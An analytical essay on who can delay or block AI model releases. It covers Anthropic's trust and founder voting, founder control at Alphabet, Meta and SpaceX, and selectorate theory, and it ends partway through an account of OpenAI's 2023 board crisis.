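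The founders' votes alone would not remove Amodei as chief executive, because that requires a majority of the directors and the founders elect only a minority. Their votes could probably remove him from the board. Four founders who wanted to stop a release because they thought the model was too dangerous would also need the support of at least one of the trust's directors, unless they could persuade Amodei or the Responsible Scaling Officer to withhold approval.

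### Overriding the trust

When Anthropic set up the trust, it expected most changes to the trust's terms to need the agreement of the trustees and of either the board or the other shareholders. It also added what it called a "failsafe", which would let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic reasoned that the trust was an experiment and might go wrong. The company has not published the trust agreement, and loops found no such override in the charter.

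Fried and Reiter, writing before the share sale, called this provision a "kill switch" for investors. They expected it to discourage the trust's directors from doing anything that most shareholders strongly opposed. They also thought investors would hesitate to use it when humanity was actually at risk, for fear of public criticism or government intervention. Such hesitation is plausible if the danger is obvious, but people deciding on a release are more likely to disagree about whether there is a danger.

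In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees could together overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which count only on certain matters. The company distributes these shares almost entirely according to how much stock each employee has pledged to charity.

If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei for insisting on a dangerous launch, the founders and staff, if they sided with him, could use their votes to curb the trust and then bring him back. The dismissal would be much more likely to last if they were divided. The trust is therefore a better check on a chief executive who has lost the confidence of colleagues than on one whose colleagues all support a bad decision.

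### Is the trust independent, and does it know enough?

The argument that Anthropic's trustees are independent is stronger than the argument that they aren't. Anthropic says they are independent of both management and investors, hold no equity and take no share of its profits. Amodei also can't dismiss a trustee for displeasing him. Their independence is still open to doubt because Anthropic's board chose the first five and the company is consulted on new ones. Trustees also earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and each needs the other trustees' votes to stay on after a year.

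The directors the trustees elect are less detached from Anthropic than the trustees themselves. In April 2026, according to Fried and Reiter, one of the trust's four directors was Daniela Amodei, who would have had to help oversee her brother, the chief executive. By October she held one of the seats that ordinary shareholders elected. Hastings has a small number of shares, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the public offering. Liddell proposed to buy about $3 million worth. Such stakes are normal for directors, and Hastings would not personally profit from the charitable fund. But in 2023 Anthropic said that directors tend to favour shareholders partly because companies often pay directors in stock.

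The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from needing an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic had used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Her appointment matters less than it would at another company because the trust has the final say over most of the board seats.

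The trustees' expertise is harder to assess. The first five included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. By October 2026, the only one of the five still serving was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. The fifth seat was empty. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was no longer listed as a trustee.

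None of the four is known mainly for work on AI safety. thezvi wrote that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic says it chooses trustees for expertise in a wide range of areas, and that Bernanke will help it anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. A better defence is that the trust's main job is to choose directors, who can hire people to examine the models. Shah and Bernanke may be very good at judging whether a chief executive is being honest with them. This defence is weaker when the trust itself has to approve a Risk Report, because the trustees then need to judge whether its technical argument is sound. High turnover makes that harder, since each new trustee has to learn how the company tests its models.

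Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite problem, that people who answer to nobody may use their power badly. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to let a group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company selling their ice cream in Israel. Unilever overrode them the following year and gave that company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently. The directors had hurt Unilever's investors and made permanent the sales they wanted to end.

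Fried and Reiter's study covers only three companies, one of which is an ice cream maker, so it can't show how often such arrangements fail. They admit they don't know why Anthropic has avoided a similar crisis. But the ice cream company's case illustrates a danger for any body that can do little besides refuse. Unilever, which controlled the money and the operations, found a way around the directors' refusal.

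### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. Meta develops its models in-house. In each of these companies, the head of an AI division answers to the chief executive of the whole company, who also oversees many other products.

Founders dominate the voting at all three. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls more than half of its votes but owns less than 15 per cent of its shares. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, is entitled to about 42 per cent of the company's profits but controls more than 80 per cent of the votes, according to *The governance of dual class firms* (2026). Musk and a few other insiders hold shares with ten votes each, while the public's shares have one. Either man's board could dismiss him, but he could then use his votes to elect new directors who would reinstate him.

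Alphabet differs because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of the votes between them, but neither runs the company. Together they can have the chief executive replaced, including for delaying a model against their wishes. If they supported the delay, other shareholders could not remove the chief executive over it.

None of the three companies is known to have an outside body that can halt a release, as the SSC can at OpenAI. The table shows what it would take to overrule or replace the chief executive at each of the five companies.

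| | Who chooses the directors | Votes that would remove the chief executive | Votes that would block a release against the chief executive's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | Four of the seven company directors | Three of the four SSC members, if the committee decides by majority; or a majority of the company's directors |
| Anthropic | The LTBT chooses a majority; the founders' share normally decides the rest | A majority of the directors, which the LTBT's directors can supply if its seats are full | A majority of the directors; the Responsible Scaling Officer, by refusing approval; the LTBT, if the Risk Report relies heavily on competitors |
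| Alphabet | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding most of the votes | A majority of the directors, whom Page and Brin can together replace | A majority of the directors |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, through his votes | A majority of the directors, but Zuckerberg could replace them | A majority of the directors, with the same risk |
| SpaceX | Musk, through his votes | A majority of the directors, but Musk could replace them | A majority of the directors, with the same risk |

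### Does protection from shareholders make a leader more cautious?

Founders often defend their extra votes as a way to resist short-term pressure, and at an AI developer that argument extends to safety. If delaying a model costs billions of dollars, shareholders may want to remove whoever delayed it. Anthropic's founders don't have to worry much about that. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reported that the company warned investors its decisions might conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests".

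The same votes protect a leader who takes too many risks. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company pushed back. Zuckerberg had the votes to ignore them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. The activists might also have lost if all shares had carried equal votes, since most large investors may not have shared their concerns, but they would have had a chance of persuading a majority.

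Insulating a founder from shareholders therefore helps only if the founder is more careful than they are. It lets a careful founder postpone a launch that investors want, but it also lets a reckless one go ahead after investors start to worry about lawsuits or a disaster. Someone deciding whether to trust the arrangement has to judge the founder's character, and may have to judge it again years later, because people and the pressures on them change.

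Financial returns do little to settle this. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida whose figures Lichtenberg cites, found that technology companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of very promising companies can probably demand extra votes more easily, which could explain much of the gap. And a company can reward its shareholders while exposing everyone else to serious risks.

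Anthropic's founders do not seem to plan to slow down alone, though they are free to. thezvi read the filing as saying that any slowdown in AI development had to cover the whole industry. The company told investors that it would lose to rivals unless it used AI to build better AI faster. The founders may be right that stopping alone would achieve little, but their 50.1 per cent protects them from challenge whether they continue or stop.

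Anthropic has safeguards against a careless chief executive that Meta and SpaceX lack. Amodei needs the agreement of three other founders to direct the special share, and the trust's directors can dismiss him even if all seven founders object. OpenAI's Foundation can replace Altman without investor approval. At both companies, these safeguards depend on a small group of people being willing to act against the chief executive.

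## Why might a leader who depends on a few backers avoid a delay?

A chief executive who wants to hold a model back has to keep the support of the people who could remove them. Selectorate theory describes what leaders must give their backers to keep that support. Political scientists developed it to explain how kings, presidents and dictators stay in office. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2005; first published 2003) sets out the theory at length, and *The Dictator's Handbook* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2011) extends it to companies.

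The theory starts from the observation that nobody rules alone. Everyone with some say in who leads belongs to the selectorate, whose size is S. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office, and its size is W. W can be much smaller than S. In the Soviet Union, every adult had to vote, but only a small group inside the Communist Party could remove the general secretary.

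Leaders can reward their backers with private goods, such as jobs, contracts and bribes, which only the backers receive, or provide public goods, such as fair courts and national defence, which benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) give an example in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*. A leader can spend $1,000 on a public good worth $20 to each person, or split the money among the backers. If there are ten backers, each would get $100 and prefer the cash, but if there are a hundred, each would get only $10 and prefer the public good.

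Most leaders provide a mixture. Suppose a leader has 100 units to spend, puts x into a good that everyone shares and divides the rest equally among W backers. Each backer gets

√x + (100 − x)/W

Because of the square root, each extra unit of the shared good is worth less than the one before. Moving a unit from private rewards to the shared good adds about 1/(2√x) to a backer's total and subtracts 1/W. These are equal when √x = W/2, so the best x is W²/4, or the whole budget if that is smaller.

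| Backers (W) | Spent on the shared good | What each backer gets | What each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25 | 21.25 | 2.5 |
| 15 | 56.25 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Whatever the leader's character, one with five backers spends about a sixteenth of the budget on things that benefit everyone, while one with fifteen spends more than half. The five backers also have good reason to keep others out, since tripling the coalition would halve what each of them gets.

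### Why loyalty can be cheap

The number of people who could replace a backer also matters. Suppose the leader with five backers now gives only private rewards, and each backer values a payment next year at 80 per cent of the same payment this year. A rival offers to split all 100 units equally among five people who switch sides, giving each 20.

A new leader can drop the people who helped, so the offer is less generous than it looks. *Holding On To Power* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2024), an extract from their handbook, reports that 12 of the 21 ministers Fidel Castro appointed in January 1959 had resigned or lost their posts by the end of the year. In the 2002 model, the new leader eventually picks a permanent coalition from the whole selectorate, so a defector's chance of a lasting place is W/S, the coalition's size divided by the selectorate's.

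If the leader spends m units a year, each backer gets m/5 every year, and that stream of payments is worth m today (because 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² and so on adds up to 5). Switching is worth 20 now, plus a W/S chance of the same yearly payments from next year on, which makes 20 + 0.8 × (W/S) × m. The backers will stay if m is at least

20 / (1 − 0.8 × W/S)

When the selectorate grows from ten to a hundred, a defector's chance of keeping a place falls from one in two to one in twenty, and the amount the leader must spend each year to hold the coalition together falls from about 33 units to about 21. Louis XIV of France enlarged his selectorate by opening the officer ranks and the court to newcomers, which made every existing supporter easier to replace.

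The leader in the larger selectorate has 79 units left to spend on anything. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that some autocrats steal such money, while others put it into public works, successfully in Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and disastrously in Mao's China. A chief executive whose backers stay loyal for little money could spend the surplus on a slower launch. Leaders have this freedom when their coalition is small relative to the selectorate, but the theory doesn't predict that they will use it well.

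### The theory applied to companies

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith put most listed companies in the same category as autocracies with rigged elections. Such a company may have millions of shareholders, but its chief executive usually needs the support of no more than 10 to 15 people, mostly directors and senior managers. These backers receive private rewards in the form of salaries, perks and share options. The public goods are dividends and a higher share price, which benefit every shareholder but nobody outside the company.

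Their main example is Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker. When Carly Fiorina became its chief executive in 1999, she inherited a board of 14 that included three relatives of the founders. By 2001 it had shrunk to ten. That year she announced a merger with Compaq, a competitor. Walter Hewlett and David Woodley Packard, the founders' sons, urged shareholders to vote against the board, but lost. The merger put five Compaq directors on a board of 11, and Fiorina presumably expected them to support her. In 2004 the directors' pay roughly doubled to between $200,000 and $220,000, while the dividend stayed at 32 cents a share.

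She still left under pressure in February 2005, when the shares were worth about $20, down from $53.43 on the day before the company announced her appointment. They closed 7 per cent higher on the day her departure was announced (Fortune, 2015). Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that higher fees could not win over directors who owned a lot of stock. An extra $100,000 a year does little to offset a fall of more than 60 per cent in the value of a large shareholding.

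A simpler explanation is that boards dismiss chief executives who do badly. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith can also only infer why Fiorina changed the board. Later events at the company fit their theory better. After removing her, the board split the posts of chair and chief executive so that no one would become so powerful again. Within a year the directors who had led the revolt were gone, and her successor, Mark Hurd, later held both posts. Hurd lost the job four years later over a personal scandal, although the company was doing very well.

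### What a delay costs a backer

Consider a backer whose stake in an AI developer is worth $1 billion. Waiting three months to fix a fault would reduce its value by 3 per cent, or $30 million, because some customers would go elsewhere. Launching now could lead to an accident that halves the stake, and waiting would prevent that accident. If p is the chance of the accident, the backer gains from waiting only if

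p × $500 million > $30 million

which means that p must exceed 6 per cent. If the chance is 4 per cent, the backer expects to lose $20 million by launching and $30 million by waiting, and so prefers to launch.

If the accident would also cost people outside the company $20 billion, a 4 per cent chance of an accident gives them an expected loss of $800 million from the launch. The backer's calculation doesn't include that loss, so the threshold would still be 6 per cent if outsiders stood to lose $200 billion or nothing. Adding the outsiders' $20 billion to the backer's $500 million would lower the threshold to about 0.15 per cent. A full accounting would also have to include the other shareholders and anyone who would benefit from having the model sooner.

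Lawsuits, fines and angry customers can give the backer a reason to care about harm to outsiders, because they reduce the value of the stake after an accident. But shareholders don't normally have to pay a company's debts, so the most this backer can lose is $1 billion. Even if an accident were certain to bankrupt the company, the threshold would fall only to 3 per cent. It would fall further if the backer cared about outsiders for other reasons, or if a government penalised the company for launching whether or not an accident followed.

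The threshold rises from 6 to 12 per cent if waiting removes only half the risk. It rises to 20 per cent if a competitor would use the three months to take customers permanently and the delay would cost the backer 10 per cent of the stake. The backer must also estimate the chance of an accident, often with far less information than the people who tested the model.

A chief executive may care about outsiders and want to wait at 4 per cent. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith advise leaders who want to survive never to take money from supporters to make other people's lives better. They take this to be how politics works, whether or not it's admirable. In this example, though, the delay costs the backer an expected $10 million, or 1 per cent of the stake. Few backers would start a fight over that, particularly if they had no better candidate and might lose their own influence. The pressure becomes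 serious when delays are long or frequent, or when the backers are already unhappy, as they were at Hewlett-Packard.

Enlarging the coalition would not necessarily help outsiders. In a democracy, many of the people harmed by a bad policy can vote. A chief executive who had to satisfy ten thousand shareholders instead of ten directors would have more reason to raise the share price, but outsiders harmed by the model still wouldn't have a vote. Who is in the coalition matters more than its size. Anthropic's trustees and most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors hold their positions partly because they are supposed to care about something other than the value of a stake. If they do, the 6 per cent threshold doesn't apply to them.

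### Promises, suppliers and departures

Selectorate theory treats backers as people whom the leader pays. James March's 1962 paper *The Business Firm as a Political Coalition* gives a richer account. March saw the executive as a "political broker" among people who want different things, as Gibbons (2019) explains in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*. Neither money alone nor agreement on a single goal can settle their differences. March and Richard Cyert later observed that leaders often win support by promising a policy. Gibbons gives the example of a business school dean who wins over most of the faculty by promising to favour some fields over others.

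A chief executive at an AI developer might have promised the sales team a model by June, a large customer early access, and the research group the chips that the current model is using. Delaying the launch would break all three promises, even if nobody's shares fall. Promises can also give the chief executive a reason to delay. If they recruited researchers by promising that safety would come before launch dates, releasing a model over those researchers' objections would break that promise.

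Some of the people a leader depends on have no vote. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) studies how organisations cope with outsiders who control things they need. Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, list Pfeffer and Salancik's three tests of dependence: how much the organisation needs the resource, how freely the supplier can withhold it, and how hard it is to find elsewhere. Every company needs electricity, for instance, but is less dependent on the electricity company because it can't simply refuse to sell it.

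A developer that trains its models in one supplier's data centres may have nowhere else to get the chips it needs to survive. The supplier's power over a release then depends largely on the contract. It has little power if it must provide the chips whatever the developer decides. But if it can renegotiate the price every year or give scarce chips to another customer, the developer's chief executive has to consider what the supplier wants. That may be a launch, especially if the supplier earns money whenever customers use the model.

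Davis and Cobb (2009) stress in their review, *Resource Dependence Theory*, that dependence can run both ways. General Motors needed car bodies from Fisher Body, which relied on General Motors to buy most of what it made. A supplier that has built data centres for one developer may have no other customer for them, which would make it hard to punish that developer for a delay.

Pfeffer and Salancik list ways for a company to reduce its dependence on a supplier. The least restrictive is to find other suppliers. The company can also form an alliance, give the supplier a seat on its board or merge with it. A board seat gives the supplier a reason to want the company to survive, but also a say in running it. Davis and Cobb report that by the 1990s executives mostly thought such seats were a bad idea, and that major buyers and suppliers rarely shared directors. They also warn that much of the early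 evidence compared whole industries, so it may reveal little about individual companies.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse: people can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). A credible threat to leave can make a complaint more effective, but if those who care most leave first, the organisation loses its best critics. An AI developer whose most worried researchers resign over one launch may therefore face less opposition to the next. Exit can also work against caution when engineers who are impatient with delays join a competitor that releases models faster.

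### How good is the evidence?

Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues tested their theory on data from many countries. But countries with large winning coalitions are usually democracies, and democracies might provide more public goods for reasons other than coalition size. Researchers normally handle this by including both coalition size and democracy in one statistical analysis, which estimates the effect of each with the other held fixed. The book instead replaced the democracy measure with only the part of it that coalition size could not predict.

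*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that this method attributed to coalition size all the effects it shared with democracy, exactly as if the analysis had left democracy out. Clarke and Stone reran the tests with democracy included properly. Of 70 estimated effects, 28 were no longer statistically significant and five became significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated 64 of the 70. For example, the book had reported that people in countries with the largest coalitions lived nearly 13.5 years longer than those in countries with the smallest. Clarke and Stone thought this figure was more than four times too large. They acknowledged that the theory might still be right and the data at fault.

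*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008), a reply to the critics, accepted their criticism of the method but not their conclusion. Its new tests controlled for other aspects of democracy without using the disputed technique. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and these effects were statistically significant. It also explained more of the variation than the other aspects of democracy did for 25 of the 31.

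After the exchange, the claim that larger coalitions lead to more public goods still has reasonable support, though the effects are probably smaller than the book reported. The original measures were crude, with only five possible values for coalition size and three for selectorate size. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) have since built a measure from newer data in *A new indicator of coalition size*. The evidence is weaker for the claim that a low ratio of coalition to selectorate lets leaders keep their backers loyal with smaller rewards. This ratio and coalition size had a correlation of 0.99 in the book's data, so the book's tests could hardly separate their effects.

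Bausch's laboratory experiment in *Coalition Formation and Selectorate Theory* tested the argument about loyalty more directly. Groups competed for a prize, which the winning leader then divided. Leaders who needed only a few supporters rewarded only those people and kept their loyalty in later rounds, while supporting a leader with a large coalition brought no future advantage. This suggests that people respond to the incentives as the theory predicts, at least when the stakes are small and the rules are clear.

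None of these tests covered companies, where the rules can be less clear. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of applying the theory to autocracies, questions how useful its concepts are where formal rules don't settle who takes over. A company's charter specifies who can vote, but it omits the researchers, suppliers and customers whose support a chief executive may need just as much.

### Where companies differ from states

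Leaving a company is usually easier than leaving a country, and an engineer who objects to a decision can often have another job within weeks. Selectorate theory implies that a leader can give less to people who are easy to replace and still keep their loyalty. Many people could serve as directors, but far fewer know how to train the most capable models. A chief executive may therefore worry more about losing fifty researchers without votes than about annoying thousands of voting shareholders.

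Investors can leave too, by selling their shares. That may lower the share price, but someone else then owns the shares and the chief executive still has the job. A company can replace its investors more easily than a dictator can replace the army. This protects a profitable company better than one that has to raise money every year, because new investors can refuse to fund a delay.

Founders who control enough shareholder votes, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, need almost nobody's permission to stay in charge. No government works quite like this, since even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who might change sides. A founder still depends on staff and suppliers, but they can apply pressure only by withholding their work or their chips. If they don't, whether to delay a release depends largely on what the founder wants.

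Selectorate theory also assumes that leaders want above all to keep their position. This is reasonable for a dictator who might otherwise face prison or execution, but a dismissed chief executive usually leaves rich and can start another company. Some chief executives may prefer losing the job to releasing a model they think is dangerous, and the theory gives little help in estimating how many would.

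### Predictions that cases could refute

A reviewer for the Independent Institute, a think tank, found the analysis in *The Logic of Political Survival* persuasive but complained that it sometimes seemed to explain historical events after the fact. Explanations of AI developers' decisions could easily have the same problem, because someone can always find a backer who wanted the model released after a launch, or one who feared an accident after a delay. A fair test has to identify the backers, and what they stood to gain or lose, from evidence that predates the decision. One exception wouldn't refute any of the following predictions, but several clear ones should count against them.

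- Delays should be more common when an accident would hurt the company's backers than when it would mostly hurt outsiders. The prediction fails if developers hold models back just as often, and at similar cost, for dangers that would hardly affect the company.

- A chief executive whom investors can remove should rarely impose a long delay that costs them a lot and protects only other people. Several such chief executives doing so and keeping their jobs would be strong evidence against the theory.

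- Leaders whom nobody can easily remove should differ more from one another than leaders who depend on investors, because their own views matter more. If secure and insecure leaders make much the same decisions under the same competitive pressure, control of the votes matters less than the theory implies.

- Laws that make backers pay for harm to outsiders should lead to more delays, mostly for the kinds of harm that the law covers. No change after a large increase in liability would suggest that backers' losses don't drive these decisions.

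- Directors with the formal right to dismiss a chief executive should struggle to make a dismissal last if staff and suppliers side with the chief executive and can take their work or their chips elsewhere. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, so that case is a direct test. The prediction fails if boards regularly win such fights without first securing other staff or suppliers.

- Staff should have more influence over a release when they are hard to replace and ready to leave together. It would count against this if companies ignored united threats from scarce researchers as readily as they ignored complaints from people they could replace within a month.

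## What did OpenAI's 2023 board crisis show about the power to remove a leader?

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By Tuesday night it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were giving up their seats. The board had the legal right to remove him, but OpenAI's staff and Microsoft, who had no vote, could have left the directors in charge of a company with almost no employees.

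OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023 but did not block a release. A law firm that reviewed the episode found that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. The crisis still matters for releases, because a board may have to dismiss a chief executive who refuses to comply with its decision on a release.

### Four votes out of six

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI in 2023. Its six members were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer website Quora, McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology. OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the dismissal that none of the three owned shares in the company.

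The independent directors made up only half the board, so they needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman. With it, they won 4–0, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). They also removed Brockman from the board but wanted him to stay on as president.

Much of the detail comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft, which went to trial in the spring of 2026. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused them of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The witnesses testified under oath, but many had reputations or money at stake, and Musk's lawyers selected many of the documents.

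Sutskever testified in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until several directors had left and most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He said he wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the three independent directors, accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against one another. He sent it to the directors in a disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

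The majority for removing Altman was fragile. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If an ally of Altman's had taken her seat, the board could have split three to three on removing him.

The board said publicly that it removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it, which made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples.

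### What the directors said Altman had kept from them

The best-known example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. Toner and McCauley found out from screenshots on Twitter, according to court documents that GeekWire examined. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

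Altman replied that the launch was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. He accepted that he had probably not emailed the directors about this release. Both accounts could be true, since directors can discuss a product for months without knowing when it will launch. But if they did not know about this launch beforehand, they could not have delayed it, even if they had the formal authority to do so.

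In a 2024 podcast interview quoted in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, Toner also said that Altman hadn't told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She accused him of giving the board inaccurate information on several occasions. In her trial testimony, she attributed the dismissal to "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause (Fortune (2026)).

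Some complaints concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip this review, as Futurism reported. Sutskever's memo contained a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, which was released shortly before the crisis. Musk's lawyers argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review.

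The evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was released without safety board review is weaker than the evidence about ChatGPT. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether the model had gone through the safety board, Sutskever said he didn't know. He had heard about it from Murati and had not checked with Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in dispute. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman misinformed her, but not necessarily the claim that the model was released without review.

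In an earlier case, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before the safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied the test, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out, according to *Letter from Sen. Warren and Rep. Trahan to Sam Altman*.

At the trial, Altman denied trying to deceive the board and blamed "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026)). He also denied misleading anyone at the company (SiliconANGLE (2026)). McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). She had joined the board believing that its structure could resist pressure from investors, but that depended on the company's leaders keeping the directors informed.

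### What the review found

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his firing. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners.

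This is compatible with the complaints about safety reviews, because a director can believe that every current product is safe and still doubt that the chief executive would warn the board about a dangerous one. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons for removing Altman, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. But it found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

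OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't check how WilmerHale reached these conclusions. The two directors who oversaw the review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence. The summary also contains findings that favour the old board, which makes a whitewash less likely.

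### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday evening the directors told Murati that she would become interim chief executive. The next day she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before Sutskever told Altman of his removal on a video call. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but the board had not consulted it. By Friday night Brockman had resigned, along with Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and several other researchers. Many more employees contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would leave too. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and describing an "evil coup".

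On Saturday morning Nadella texted Altman that he had an idea, and by 8:25 that evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Nadella later put the cost of taking on OpenAI's staff at about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested shares. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, gives a figure of up to $29 billion.

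The board meanwhile considered a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited about the idea on a call that weekend but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever opposed the merger, while the other directors were more receptive. The talks ended very quickly. A merger would probably have needed Microsoft's consent, because the company's 2019 investment had given it an effective veto.

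At a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that allowing this could be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit created to make AI safe might prefer to close its company rather than let it do harm, but if the staff moved to Microsoft together, they would continue their work at a company that no nonprofit controlled.

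On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, but as interim chief executive she led the effort to bring Altman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Shear then threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing. On Sunday night Nadella publicly offered jobs to Altman and key members of his team, and Microsoft extended the offer to all OpenAI employees.

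On Monday most of OpenAI's staff threatened in a letter to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. More than 750 employees eventually signed, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, an automated summary of trial coverage. Other accounts refer only to hundreds, so the exact number is less certain than the scale. Sutskever also signed. *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023) reported his public statement that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. At the trial he explained that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

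Without Altman and Brockman, the board had only four members. The three independent directors gave in even though they could still have outvoted Sutskever and kept Altman out.

### The terms of return

Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Taylor, a software executive, became chair, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. The new board would investigate the events that led to Altman's dismissal.

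Altman and Microsoft's executives texted about possible directors on the Tuesday. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, who had sat on Amazon's board, because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Scott called Greene a "strong, strong no" (GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*). Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024.

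Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was too unpredictable to have so much influence over Altman's future, but Altman accepted him. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. He also denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors had formally appointed the new ones. Still, the messages show that Altman wanted Microsoft's approval before settling on a board, even though Microsoft had no right to choose any directors.

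Altman's main concessions had little lasting effect on him. In March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, the board expressed full confidence in him and gave him back his seat. The directors most interested in safety had by then lost their seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Nadella said he had mostly proposed business leaders because he didn't think safety was the problem. He thought the board needed enough maturity to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

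### Whose support mattered

The four directors had enough votes to choose the chief executive, but they were not what selectorate theory calls a winning coalition. Nobody could run OpenAI without its researchers, and Microsoft had made it easier for them to leave. The table lists the groups whose support mattered and what each stood to lose.

| Group | Power over the outcome | What it stood to lose |
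|---|---|---|
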